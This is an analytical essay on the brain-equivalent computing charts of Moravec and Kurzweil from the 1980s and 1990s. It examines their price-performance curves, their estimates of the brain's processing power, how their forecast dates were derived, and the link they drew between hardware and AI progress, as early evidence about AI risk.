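# Brain-equivalent computing charts of the 1980s and 1990s as early evidence about AI risk

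## What the charts showed and what was argued from them

Brain-equivalent computing charts compare the amount of computing a fixed sum of money buys each year with an estimate of the human brain's processing power. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, published the best-known ones in the 1980s and 1990s. Both men extended the curve into the future to find the year it would reach the brain's level, and forecast machines of human ability at about that time. Some writers then asked whether such machines would be safe. This makes the charts early quantitative evidence about AI risk, the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) does harm on a very large scale.

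### How to read one

A typical chart has years along the bottom and the computing speed that $1,000 bought up the side, with one dot for each machine. The line through the dots is a price-performance curve. The chart also marks the estimated power of various animals' nervous systems, with the human brain near the top. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) bases its curve on 150 machines dating from 1900 to 1997, beginning with mechanical calculators.

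Moravec chose $1,000 for economic reasons. In 1998 the largest supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars. He estimated that they were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's computing power and expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he doubted that anyone would use such an expensive machine to do what any person can do when physicists needed it for calculations that no person could do. He argued that human-like machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than humans, and he considered $1,000 a reasonable price for the "brain". So the year he read off the chart was when he expected such machines to become worth building, which was later than when he expected them to become possible.

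Moravec measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is a basic processor command such as adding two numbers. The first Apple Macintosh, sold in 1984, ran at half a MIPS. Moravec estimated the brain's speed at 100 million MIPS by comparing the retina with robot vision programs and scaling up. Other writers count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers that may have a fractional part, and measure speed in FLOP/s, the number done per second. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a looser unit, the "op", and in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) he put the brain between 10^14 and 10^17 ops per second. The lower figure equals Moravec's 100 million MIPS. The difference between an instruction and a FLOP is small compared with the thousandfold range in Bostrom's estimate.

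All of these figures describe run-time compute, the computing a system uses while it works, and exclude the computing used to produce the system. Moravec did not plot this second quantity, though he knew it could be much larger. He imagined factories training robots on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the processor inside each robot.

The vertical axis of Moravec's chart is logarithmic, which means that each step up multiplies the value by a fixed amount instead of adding a fixed amount. Each major division stands for a thousandfold increase. An ordinary scale would have been impractical because computing per dollar rose more than a billionfold over the period the chart covers, and nearly every machine before the 1990s would lie flat along the bottom edge.

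A logarithmic scale also turns steady doubling into a straight line. Suppose $1,000 buys an amount of computing C₀ today and the doubling time is T years. After t years the same money buys

C = C₀ × 2^(t/T),

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

log C = log C₀ + (t/T) × log 2.

On a logarithmic scale, a quantity that doubles at a fixed interval plots as a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so it grows roughly a thousandfold in twenty years if it doubles every two years, and in ten years if it doubles every year. Moravec's line curved upward, and he captioned it as growth faster than exponential. He found a thousandfold gain between 1900 and 1940, which works out to a doubling every four years, and a millionfold gain between 1940 and 1980, or a doubling every two. He gave a doubling time of 18 months for the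 1980s and 12 months for the late 1990s.

People often call this trend Moore's law, but Moore's own claim was narrower. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, wrote that the number of components on a chip at minimum component cost had grown by "roughly a factor of two per year" (quoted in dw2blog's *Anticipating the singularity*, 2008). In 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years. Bostrom complained that it was unclear what the law meant, since writers disagreed about the doubling time and shifted from the density of a chip to its speed. He proposed keeping the name for growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, which is what Moravec plotted. Moravec's curve also starts some sixty years before the integrated circuit existed and covers gears, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. Much of its appeal to people who trusted it was that the trend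 had already continued through several changes of technology.

The last step in reading a chart is extrapolation, which means extending a pattern beyond the data on the assumption that whatever produced it will continue. The crossing date is the year in which the extended curve reaches the brain's level. *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (Solomonoff 1985) gives a small example. Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of the theory of machine learning, put the cost of one machine equal to a human brain at $10 million in 1985 and assumed that computing per dollar would double every four years. Forty years allow ten doublings, so by 2025 the price should fall about a thousandfold, to $10,000, and $100 million should buy 10,000 such machines. The result depends on the starting estimate and on the doubling time holding for forty years. Bostrom thought Moore's law had little predictive power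 beyond about fifteen years, after which a forecaster would have to ask directly what physics allows.

### Who made the forecasts, and for whom

Forecasts of human-level machines are older than the charts. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) for a collection of speculations by scientists. He guessed that a machine able to design better machines would arrive in 1978. He estimated its cost from the roughly ten billion neurons of the human cerebral cortex, each with perhaps a hundred branches, but admitted this might be too high because electronic parts would run about a million times as fast as neurons. This was a brain estimate of a sort, but Good had no price curve to compare it with.

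In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, published in an academic journal of environmental studies, Good (1970) sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come. He repeated an earlier argument that people would build an "ultra-intelligent machine", one far beyond any human intellect, within a few decades. He stressed its dangers as well as its promise and suggested founding an association to deal with them.

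Moravec came to the question because slow computing frustrated his own work. As a doctoral student at Stanford in the 1970s, he was trying to make a vehicle avoid obstacles using a television camera, and his program needed several minutes of computing for every picture. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) told fellow AI researchers that their computers were about a millionth as powerful as the nervous systems they hoped to match. He thought this explained much of the field's disappointing progress and that electronics could close the gap in a decade.

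Moravec followed it with a less technical version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978). It included a logarithmic diagram that placed a sponge, a slug, a bee, a chimpanzee, a human and a sperm whale among machines ranging from a pocket calculator to a Cray supercomputer. The diagram's axes were processing power and, roughly, storage, and it had no years on it. A separate table showed the price of a transistor falling from $100 in the early 1950s to a twentieth of a cent in 1976. These were the two parts of the later argument, and Moravec combined them in the text, where he calculated that a million dollars should buy human equivalence in ten years.

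Moravec then postponed the date. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that the ten-year figure had assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme, which nobody mounted. By the mid-1980s he had decided to set out the case "more rigorously and more dispassionately" in a book for general readers, *Mind Children* (1988), where he predicted brain-equivalent power in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. A second book, *Robot* (1998), raised the estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold and lowered the computer's price to $1,000. The crossing date stayed at about 2030 because computing had been getting cheaper faster than he had expected.

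Kurzweil reached a wider public. He had founded companies that made text-reading machines for blind people, music synthesizers and speech recognition software, and he had a record of technical predictions. His first book on the subject, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, appeared in 1990. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he forecast that a $1,000 personal computer would match the brain by around 2020. He expected Moore's law to end at about the same time and another technology to continue the growth, a pattern he called the law of accelerating returns.

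Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, addressed a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in 1993. His essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), popularized the word "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unforeseeable. He drew no chart, but he relied mainly on steady progress in hardware to estimate a date, and dw2blog quotes him as saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

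Moravec's 1998 paper, the source of the chart described above, opened a new periodical called the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Bostrom publicised the paper in an email, *ANNOUNCEMENT: Moravec paper* (1998), in which he also invited readers to join the World Transhumanist Association. He published his own paper that year in a journal of futures studies. In it he used Moravec's figure as the lower bound for the brain's computing power and asked when there would be a "superintelligence", by which he meant an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

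The audience changed as the charts improved. The crude 1976 version went to working AI researchers, while the version with 150 machines reached people who bought popular science books or already belonged to a small movement that looked forward to the outcome the chart projected.

### The argument in five steps

No single author put the whole case in quite this form, but taken together their works contain an argument with five steps:

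1. Computing gets cheaper at a steady rate.
2. The brain has a processing power, and researchers can estimate it.
3. The falling price and the brain estimate meet in a given year.
4. Machines with that much power will match human abilities.
5. Such machines may be dangerous.

Steps 1 to 3 are about hardware. Anyone can check the first against old price lists. The second is much less certain, but it is still a question about neurons and computers, and the third follows from the first two by arithmetic. Step 4 is about whether people will find the programs, or the methods of learning, that turn raw speed into ability. Step 5 is about what capable machines would do, and what people would do with them. Even an accurate price-performance curve contains no data on either of these last two steps.

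The authors knew this, and they filled the gap in different ways. Moravec used an analogy with aircraft. Inventors with weak engines had struggled for years over the theory of wings, but "with enough power anything will fly", and refinement could come afterwards. By the time of *Robot* he was stating the connection flatly. *Power and Presence* (1998), his summary of the book's third chapter, opens with "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power." Bostrom was more careful. He gave software its own section, argued that engineers could copy the brain's basic principles of learning, and offered "a wild guess" that neuroscience might supply those principles in about fifteen years.

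They disagreed further about step 5. In 1978 Moravec wrote that humans would "simply be outclassed" by their machines, and he was content with this because he regarded the machines as humanity's descendants. Bostrom noted late in his paper that people might see superintelligence as a threat to the survival of the species. Someone could therefore accept a crossing date in the 2020s without alarm, or be alarmed without any crossing date, as Good's warning of 1970 shows. The hardware steps added a date to a warning, and with it a reason to attend to the matter now.

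### The contrast in need of explanation

The argument seems to have moved few scientists or governments at the time. Moravec reported in 1998 that many long-time AI researchers "scoff" at the idea of fully intelligent machines within decades and prefer to speak of centuries. Since 2018, researchers have published data series on the computing used to train real AI systems and on what those systems can do, and people who write about AI risk cite them widely. A common explanation for the difference is that the old charts had no measured link to AI capability, and that such a link later made the risk credible.

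Both parts could be wrong. Moravec offered evidence that AI performance followed hardware, including forty years of computer chess, so "no measured link" may be too strong. The later series appeared while AI products were coming into everyday use, and those products might have persuaded people without any chart. The contrast in reception may also be less sharp than it looks.

These claims can be tested only if "credible" is defined without assuming the conclusion. Here, a body of evidence is credible to the extent that scientific bodies, governments and AI developers rely on it, for instance by citing it in an official assessment, writing it into a rule or basing a safety policy on it. This definition is deliberately narrow. Kurzweil's many readers do not count towards credibility, and neither does accuracy, because a forecast can be right even if every institution ignores it.

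## How a price curve and a brain estimate gave a date

Moravec and Kurzweil needed three quantities to name a year: how much computing a fixed sum bought at the start, how long that amount took to double, and how much computing matches a brain. The first two come from the price curve. The third is by far the least certain, and Moravec's critics in 1998 gave it much attention, but the doubling time affects the date more.

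### The price curve

The doubling time fell from two years after the war to 12 months by the late 1990s, which Moravec attributed to the growth of the industry. Small computers reached ordinary consumers in the 1980s, engineers began designing chips on workstations instead of drafting boards, and the time needed to release a new generation fell from two years to under nine months. In Moravec's view, the two-year pace had become a target, and firms that wanted to grow tried to beat it.

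*Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, the caption to the chart in Moravec's book (1998), credits a New York University computer architecture class with the figures for 1987 to 1994. The dots scatter less in the 1990s than before, and Moravec thought competition had driven out the poor performers. A narrower choice of machines would also reduce the scatter, and the chart alone can't show which was the cause.

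Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted 49 "famous" calculators and computers in constant dollars. On a logarithmic scale he got a line that bent upward, as Moravec had. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He fitted a formula to the points:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11)

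Here S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year Y. Kurzweil's formula puts the year in the exponent of an exponent, so the growth rate, which is constant in ordinary exponential growth, itself grows exponentially. He called this double exponential growth. The formula gives a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950, 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years in 2023. Anyone who uses the curve to forecast therefore assumes that progress will keep getting faster.

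Kurzweil also offered a reason for the shape. The appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), sets it out in calculus. Let V be computing speed per unit cost and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to speed:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V.

These two give ordinary exponential growth. He then added spending on computing, N = c₃e^(c₄t), which also grows exponentially, so that dW/dt = c₂NV. The solution is now a double exponential:

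W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t)].

The mathematics works, but it is weak evidence. Nobody measures W separately, so the constants have to come from the same price data that the equations are supposed to explain. The model also works only if spending on computing rises exponentially throughout the forecast period.

Kurzweil's curve does not independently confirm Moravec's, because the source list for Kurzweil's chart, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, includes Moravec's data file and *Mind Children*. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) passes on a warning from the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber about data selection in Kurzweil's plots. "Famous" is a loose criterion for choosing machines, since people may remember a machine because it was unusually good for its price. Kurzweil's fitted curve is also higher than at least one of Moravec's figures. Moravec put the price of 1 MIPS in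 1990 at $1,000, while Kurzweil's formula gives about 11 MIPS for $1,000 that year.

The Yale economist William Nordhaus treated the same history as a problem in measuring productivity. In *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2002) estimated that computing performance per inflation-adjusted dollar had risen between one trillion and five trillion times since 1900, or 30 to 35 per cent a year. Kurzweil's formula gives a rise of about 250 trillion times between 1900 and 2000. Moravec and Nordhaus differ most over the years before the Second World War. Nordhaus found perhaps a tenfold improvement in the century before the war, whereas Moravec had a thousandfold improvement in forty years.

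Nordhaus's figures for computing power per dollar are nearly flat until around the Second World War, when they bend sharply and start to climb. A forecaster who fits a smoothly accelerating curve to that history is treating one break as a permanent tendency. The choice of curve changes the forecast date only modestly if the latest doubling time is right. Kurzweil's formula reaches his 2001 brain estimate late in 2023, and holding the doubling time at its value for 2000 would delay that to about 2028. Returning to a doubling every two years would delay it to about 2046.

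#### MIPS as the unit

The journal printed readers' comments on Moravec's paper together with his replies. Robin Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, complained that Moravec had not tried to anticipate objections (Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*). Anders Sandberg, who later wrote about brain emulation, questioned the use of MIPS as the unit. A MIPS rating depends heavily on the test program and on the processor's design, since one chip may need several simple instructions for what another does in a single complex one. Sandberg doubted that MIPS meant much for comparing very different machines, but he knew of no better measure and thought the error would not matter in estimates this rough.

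Moravec replied that he used MIPS only as a convenient common notation. For recent machines, he converted scores from standard test suites to MIPS, counting one point on SPEC-92 as 1 MIPS, for example, and one point on SPEC-95 as 40. He found that the suites usually agreed to within a factor of two.

Older machines are harder to rate because nobody ran those suites on them. Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers from the 1950s 60s 70s* (2023), a blog post on the surviving data, describes how analysts filled the gap. Knight scored each computer with a formula that weighted its characteristics, using measurements of scientific and commercial work, so a machine could have a separate score for each. Edward Lias published a list of operations per second for 237 systems in 1980. A chart that starts with mechanical calculators has to combine quite different kinds of figures. Still, an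 error of a factor of two hardly shows on a curve covering a trillionfold rise.

#### The $1,000 budget

The assumed budget affects the date more than the choice of unit does. If a buyer will pay $10 million instead of $1,000, the same speed is affordable about 13 doublings earlier, which is 13 years at one doubling a year and 20 years at one every 18 months. A large budget is the main reason Bostrom's dates look so early. He asked when the best experimental supercomputer would match the brain, and got 2004 to 2008 for his low brain estimate and 2015 to 2024 for his high one. He then allowed up to another decade before AI researchers would have such a machine to themselves.

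One reader, David Villa, challenged Moravec's claim that nobody would spend $20 million on an artificial human. Villa thought that proving it could be done was worth the money, given what governments spent on testing theories of particle physics. He added that $30 or $40 million might buy something beyond human ability, which could then improve itself. Moravec replied that the real cost would be hundreds of millions, and that AI, like atomic physics before the Second World War, was an oddball interest with little support. He argued that computing power grew only in proportion to spending but exponentially with time, so he preferred to keep "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020" rather than campaign for a crash programme that might save a few years.

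Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, questioned the assumption that the cheap machine had to be an ordinary general-purpose computer. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, used 256 special chips to evaluate positions. Clemmensen guessed that reprogrammable chips costing $20 each could do the same work, so that less than $6,000 of extra hardware would give a desktop computer Deep Blue's speed on other problems too. If so, the hardware for human-level AI already existed. Moravec granted that special hardware sometimes helped but thought the advantage was usually brief. He pointed out that Motorola was leaving the hardware modem business because ordinary processors had become fast enough to do the job in software.

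#### Reasons to expect the curve to continue

Moravec knew that engineers kept predicting the end of the trend. In the mid-1970s, as the smallest details on a chip approached 3 micrometres, they warned about stray atoms, heat and the wavelength of the light used in manufacturing. Progress then sped up. By 1996 the details were approaching 0.1 micrometres, a new factory cost nearly a billion dollars, and similar warnings were appearing in scientific magazines and major newspapers. He argued that solutions to the earlier problems had already existed in laboratories and had received funding when the industry needed them.

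The argument is fairly good for the next ten years. He expected existing techniques to last about that long and to deliver chips of more than 100,000 MIPS. But his estimate for the brain was 100 million MIPS, a thousand times more, and to reach it he relied on components that exploit quantum interference. At the time, researchers had demonstrated these mostly at a few degrees above absolute zero. Roughly the last ten doublings before computers were due to match the brain therefore depended on a technology that nobody had yet manufactured.

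Kurzweil made the point more general. He described each technology's growth as an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, climbs and then levels off, and argued that a new technology takes over each time an old one flattens. He was generalising from four transitions, from electromechanical devices to relays, then to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional chips to be the sixth technology in the series.

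### The brain estimate

Because a brain doesn't execute instructions, Moravec defined the MIPS rating of an animal or a machine as that of the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour. By his estimate, a computer of 100 million MIPS could imitate a person, but a person could not imitate that computer, because someone doing sums by hand manages less than a millionth of a MIPS.

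He started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because physiologists understood it well and because robot vision programs did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, gives it about 100 million neurons. Their output leaves through a million fibres, each of which reports on an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. The retina seemed to process about ten such images a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. So:

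1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The scaling factor is rough even by his own measurements. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre at that thickness has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, and the brain's volume is only 30,000 times that. A factor of 100,000 requires a retina with about a third of that volume.

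Dividing 10^14 instructions per second by the brain's 100 billion neurons gives 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Moravec admitted that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He had in mind very efficient programs that would reproduce the combined behaviour of a thousand neurons without modelling each one. He also checked the estimate against memory capacity. Computers of every era had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, and the brain has the same ratio if each of its 100 trillion synapses (the junctions between neurons) stores about a byte. This is a weak test because, as he noted, people choose the ratio in computers to suit the pace at which they work with them.

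#### Why the 1988 figure was ten times lower

Moravec had also done the retina calculation for *Mind Children* and got the same billion operations per second. In an essay in the archive of Ars Electronica, an Austrian art and technology festival, he equated the retina with one Cray 2, then among the world's fastest supercomputers, and the whole brain with ten thousand of them, or 10^13 operations per second. According to his 2004 account, he scaled up from the retina to the brain by number of neurons in *Mind Children*, but switched to volume in the later book because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

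The neuron counts in his 1998 paper don't produce the estimate of 10^13 operations per second for the brain. The paper gives 100 billion neurons for the brain and 100 million for the retina, a ratio of 1,000, which yields only 10^12. To reach 10^13 he must have used a ratio of 10,000, which would fit a brain of a trillion neurons. Either way, the result changes by a factor of ten to a hundred depending on whether one counts cells or measures volume.

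#### Is the retina typical?

Sandberg doubted that the retina could represent the whole brain. The retina is highly optimised and has a regular structure. It has to be flat to work, while the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that may pack in far more computing. Sandberg also rejected scaling by volume, because the two tissues differ too much, and preferred to count neurons. By that measure, the brain is 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. This looks like a slip, because multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by his ratio gives 1 to 10 million MIPS, which would make Moravec's figure too large.

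Moravec agreed that the retina was untypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing program to compare it with. But he defended scaling by volume. Evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones with the same material and energy, so he expected it to get the most computation out of each cubic millimetre, whatever the number of cells. He thought the retina might do either more or less computation per unit of volume than the rest of the brain. Vision is so important, and the retina has to be so thin, that evolution may have perfected it more than average tissue, in which case the estimate of 10^14 is too high. But other brain tissue doesn't need to be transparent, which may have allowed better designs there, in which case the estimate is too low. With only one tissue as a sample, he couldn't tell which was right.

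#### Counting signals instead

The other way to estimate the brain's power is to count its signals, which Sandberg also tried. He grouped the 30 billion neurons of the cortex into columns of about 100, giving roughly 10^8 columns. If each column connects to 1 per cent of the others, there are 10^14 links. At 100 spikes (nerve pulses) a second, those links carry 10^16 spike events per second. If each event takes one instruction, the total is 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

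Bostrom's upper figure also comes from counting. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10^17. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise. This redundancy accounts for the gap between his two bounds. The lower bound, based on the retina, leaves it out because a program only has to reproduce the retina's output. Bostrom saw no reason to think the retina was more redundant than the cortex, and if anything expected it to be less so. In a 2005 postscript he reported that a similar calculation for the early stages of hearing also gave about 10^14.

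In 2001 Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections and 200 calculations a second to get 2 × 10^16, which he called conservatively high. He gave the same number in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), but attributed it to simulations of particular brain regions. In his 2005 appendix he used 10^16 for reproducing what each region does and 10^19 for modelling the important behaviour of every neuron and connection. Bostrom got a similar figure, 2 × 10^19, in his postscript by scaling up the Blue Brain project, a detailed simulation of 10,000 neurons that IBM and a Swiss institute had just begun.

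In 2012 Hutter wrote that different estimates consistently pointed to between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s. He cited Kurzweil's 2005 book for all of them, so the consistency he described is within one author's survey. The wider set of estimates ranges from 10^13 to 10^19 FLOP/s, a factor of a million. Much of the spread comes from whether each author wanted the computer to reproduce the useful output of a block of tissue, every signal between neurons, or the internal behaviour of each cell.

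Moravec thought that only the first of these mattered. "It is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it," he told Sandberg. When another reader, Paul Hughes, suggested that tiny structures inside neurons might also compute and would raise the estimate at least a hundredfold, Moravec answered that his method already covered them, because whatever happens inside a retina's cells, its output is a million edge and motion signals, which a 1,000 MIPS computer can match. This reply works for the retina, but applying it to the rest of the brain requires knowing what the output is and having an efficient program that produces it.

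### The crossing date

Given a starting speed and a target, the date follows from the doubling rule. Write D for the doubling time and T for the wait. Then

T = D × log₂(target / start).

The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the target speed divided by the starting speed. Moravec used this reasoning in a simple model he wrote for Hanson. In it, an ordinary research computer starts at 100 MIPS, human-level AI needs 10^8 MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. The gap is a factor of a million, or 19.9 doublings, so the computer is fast enough in year 20. With a doubling time of 18 months the wait is 30 years, and with 24 months it is 40. Counting from 1998, these waits end in 2018, 2028 and 2038.

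The dates Moravec published, "in the 2020s" and "before 2030", fit a doubling time of 18 months better than the 12 months he gave as the current pace, so he seems to have left himself some margin.

The table applies the same formula to the rival brain figures, always starting from 100 MIPS.

| Brain figure (per second) | Where it comes from | Doublings | Years at 12 months | Years at 18 months | Years at 24 months |
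|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Moravec, 1988 | 16.6 | 17 | 25 | 33 |
| 10^14 | Moravec, 1998 | 19.9 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 10^16 | Sandberg, spike events | 26.6 | 27 | 40 | 53 |
| 10^17 | Bostrom, upper bound | 29.9 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| 10^19 | Kurzweil's 2005 figure for detailed simulation | 36.5 | 37 | 55 | 73 |

A tenfold error in the brain figure shifts the date by about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3), or a little over three years at one doubling a year. Bostrom made the same point about tracking the timing of signals more finely, which would raise his upper bound tenfold but "merely add three to five years" to the date. Kurzweil halved his brain figure between 2001 and 2005 and gave "around the year 2023" both times, and the change does move the date from his formula by less than a year. Because his curve keeps accelerating, even the thousandfold step from 10^16 to 10^19 adds only about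 nine years. His dates also vary by a few years for no stated reason. In one passage of the 2001 essay a $1,000 computer matches the brain around 2023, and in another a personal computer does so by around 2020.

This insensitivity is the best feature of the argument. Even if the brain estimate were wrong by a factor of a hundred, the crossing date would still fall in the first half of the century. But the size of the shift depends on the doubling time. The millionfold spread in the table covers 20 years if the doubling time is 12 months and 40 years if it is 24. Because the doubling time multiplies the whole wait, lengthening it from 12 to 18 months delays Moravec's date by ten years, as much as a thousandfold error in the brain figure would at a 12-month doubling time. Since the date is so insensitive to the brain figure, agreement on a date is poor evidence that anyone has measured the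 brain correctly. Forecasts whose brain figures differ a hundredfold can give dates within a decade of each other.

Kurzweil also changed the kind of calculation he counted in estimating his date. From 2000 onward, he counted the simple operation that an artificial neural network performs at each connection, because he expected this kind of calculation to become dominant. He estimated that it was at least 100 times cheaper and equated the saving with about six years. His formula is a smooth curve with no step at 2000, so it is unclear how the saving entered the result.

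### How Moravec's date moved

Moravec's own forecasts show which assumption had the most room to move. He set out their history in his 2004 account.

| When | Brain estimate (per second) | Machine and effort assumed | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
| Late 1970s | No new figure given | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
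| 1988 | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Moravec based his first estimate on switching operations in the brain, not on the retina, and compared them with switching in computer circuits. He combined the result with the price of transistors, which had fallen a hundredfold every decade, or by half every 18 months. A reply to the 1976 essay, written that year by John McCarthy, his adviser at Stanford, supports Moravec's memory of the figure. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* described a billion times existing processing power as a thousand times more than Moravec considered necessary. This implies a millionfold gap, the same as in the essay itself, and a million times the 1 MIPS machines of the day is 10^12 operations per second.

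Over 24 years the expected date slipped from the mid-1980s to about 2030, but the first and last forecasts lie on roughly the same price curve. This suggests that the slip was not the familiar pattern in which human-level AI is always a few decades away. If "a few billion dollars" means three billion, the 1974 plan needed about 330 operations per second for each dollar by 1984. The 1998 forecast needed 100 billion per dollar by 2030. That is 300 million times as many, or 28 doublings in 46 years. One doubling every 20 months is close to the rates on his chart.

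His view of who would pay had changed. He gave up first on a national programme and then on a dedicated supercomputer, and settled on a machine that any household could afford. The budget was a judgement about politics and markets, and each reduction pushed the predicted date later, by decades in total. The brain estimate also rose a hundredfold, while the price curve stayed fairly stable.

### The programs the arithmetic assumes

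None of the three inputs to the formula for T describes software, so T is the same whether or not anyone knows how to write or train a program that thinks. Kurzweil accepted this, and called the hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". In Edge's *The Singularity* he said that many observers accepted the hardware forecast and that the software was "more controversial". Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher in computational intelligence, made the point more bluntly to Moravec. The Fifth Generation project, a large earlier AI effort, had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, and Duch thought little had come of it.

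The brain estimate also depends on software, and therefore on how well people understand brains. The 100 instructions per detection in the retina calculation come from vision programs that engineers had already written and refined. The figure of 10^14 assumes the same efficiency for the whole brain, including the parts that nobody could program at all. Bostrom recognized this problem and wrote that, to manage with 10^14, researchers would have to replace groups of a thousand neurons with short, efficient programs. If they could learn to do that only by first building and studying a complete artificial brain, they would have to start nearer 10^17, about ten doublings later.

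Moravec's model for Hanson shows the assumption clearly. He started with 1,000 researchers and varied the split of money between people and machines. Dismissing half the researchers and doubling the computing power of the rest brings the date forward from year 20 to year 19, if 500 people can make the same discoveries in 19 years that 1,000 would have made in 20. Ten researchers with a $10 million supercomputer each would have enough computing power in year 14, though Moravec doubted that ten people could complete the necessary trial and error by then. Hanson replied that the model still lacked the number of trials required, the cost of each trial, and how the number of trials depended on the number of workers. He observed that if adding workers never became less efficient, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people once the hardware was cheap enough.

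Moravec supplied no such figures, but he was optimistic because evolution had produced natural intelligence in at most about 10^18 survival experiments, failures included, and he thought engineers had already reproduced much of that progress. He concluded that a feasible amount of trial and error would produce the programs. This argument doesn't show that the programs would be ready when the hardware was. He based that claim on what AI programs had achieved as their computers became faster.

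## The evidence that AI performance followed hardware

Moravec opened his 1998 paper by claiming that AI machines tend to improve at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers. His price curve could not show this, so he supported the claim with examples from robot vision and speech recognition, a history of the computers that AI researchers had used, and forty years of computer chess. Chess was the only area where anyone had measured both the machines' speed and their performance.

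### Vision, reading and speech

Moravec matched tasks in robot vision to the computer speed that each one needed.

| Speed (MIPS) | Task | Examples he gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tracking a white line, or a white spot on a mottled background | Early vision programs |
| 10 | Following complex patches of grey | Smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
| 100 | Following roads and other moderately unpredictable features | Long trips by the Navlab vehicles |
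| 1,000 | Coarse three-dimensional awareness of a space | Several stereo vision programs, including his own |
| 10,000 | Finding three-dimensional objects in clutter | Programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS |

Part of this pattern is that faster hardware runs the same program in less time. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) recalled that in 1980 the Stanford Cart, the camera-guided vehicle from his student days, took five hours to cover 30 metres. If computing took up all of that time, a machine a thousand times faster would have covered the distance in 18 seconds, about walking pace. The same program would have gone from a curiosity to a usable robot. The last row of the table rests entirely on this reasoning, since an hour's work at 10 MIPS takes 3.6 seconds at 10,000 MIPS.

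The table is weak evidence of a trend, though, because it matches anecdotes to computer speeds without a common scale of performance. Nobody can tell from it how much a vision system improves when its computer becomes ten times faster. Moravec also listed only tasks that computers had done or seemed about to do. A fair test would include tasks that stayed out of reach at 100 MIPS, and tasks that somebody later managed at 1 MIPS with a cleverer program.

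Moravec reported that in 1992 his laboratory found programming tricks that cut the computing needed for three-dimensional maps a hundredfold. That equals two steps up the table, or more than six years of hardware progress at one doubling a year.

He saw the same pattern in reading and speech. Programs that could read most printed text appeared at the end of the 1980s, when common computers reached 10 MIPS, and they relied on hand-built detectors for the parts of letters. Programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples appeared once computers exceeded 100 MIPS. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that a Carnegie Mellon group demonstrated in 1992, ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuits. It recognised several thousand words from any English speaker.

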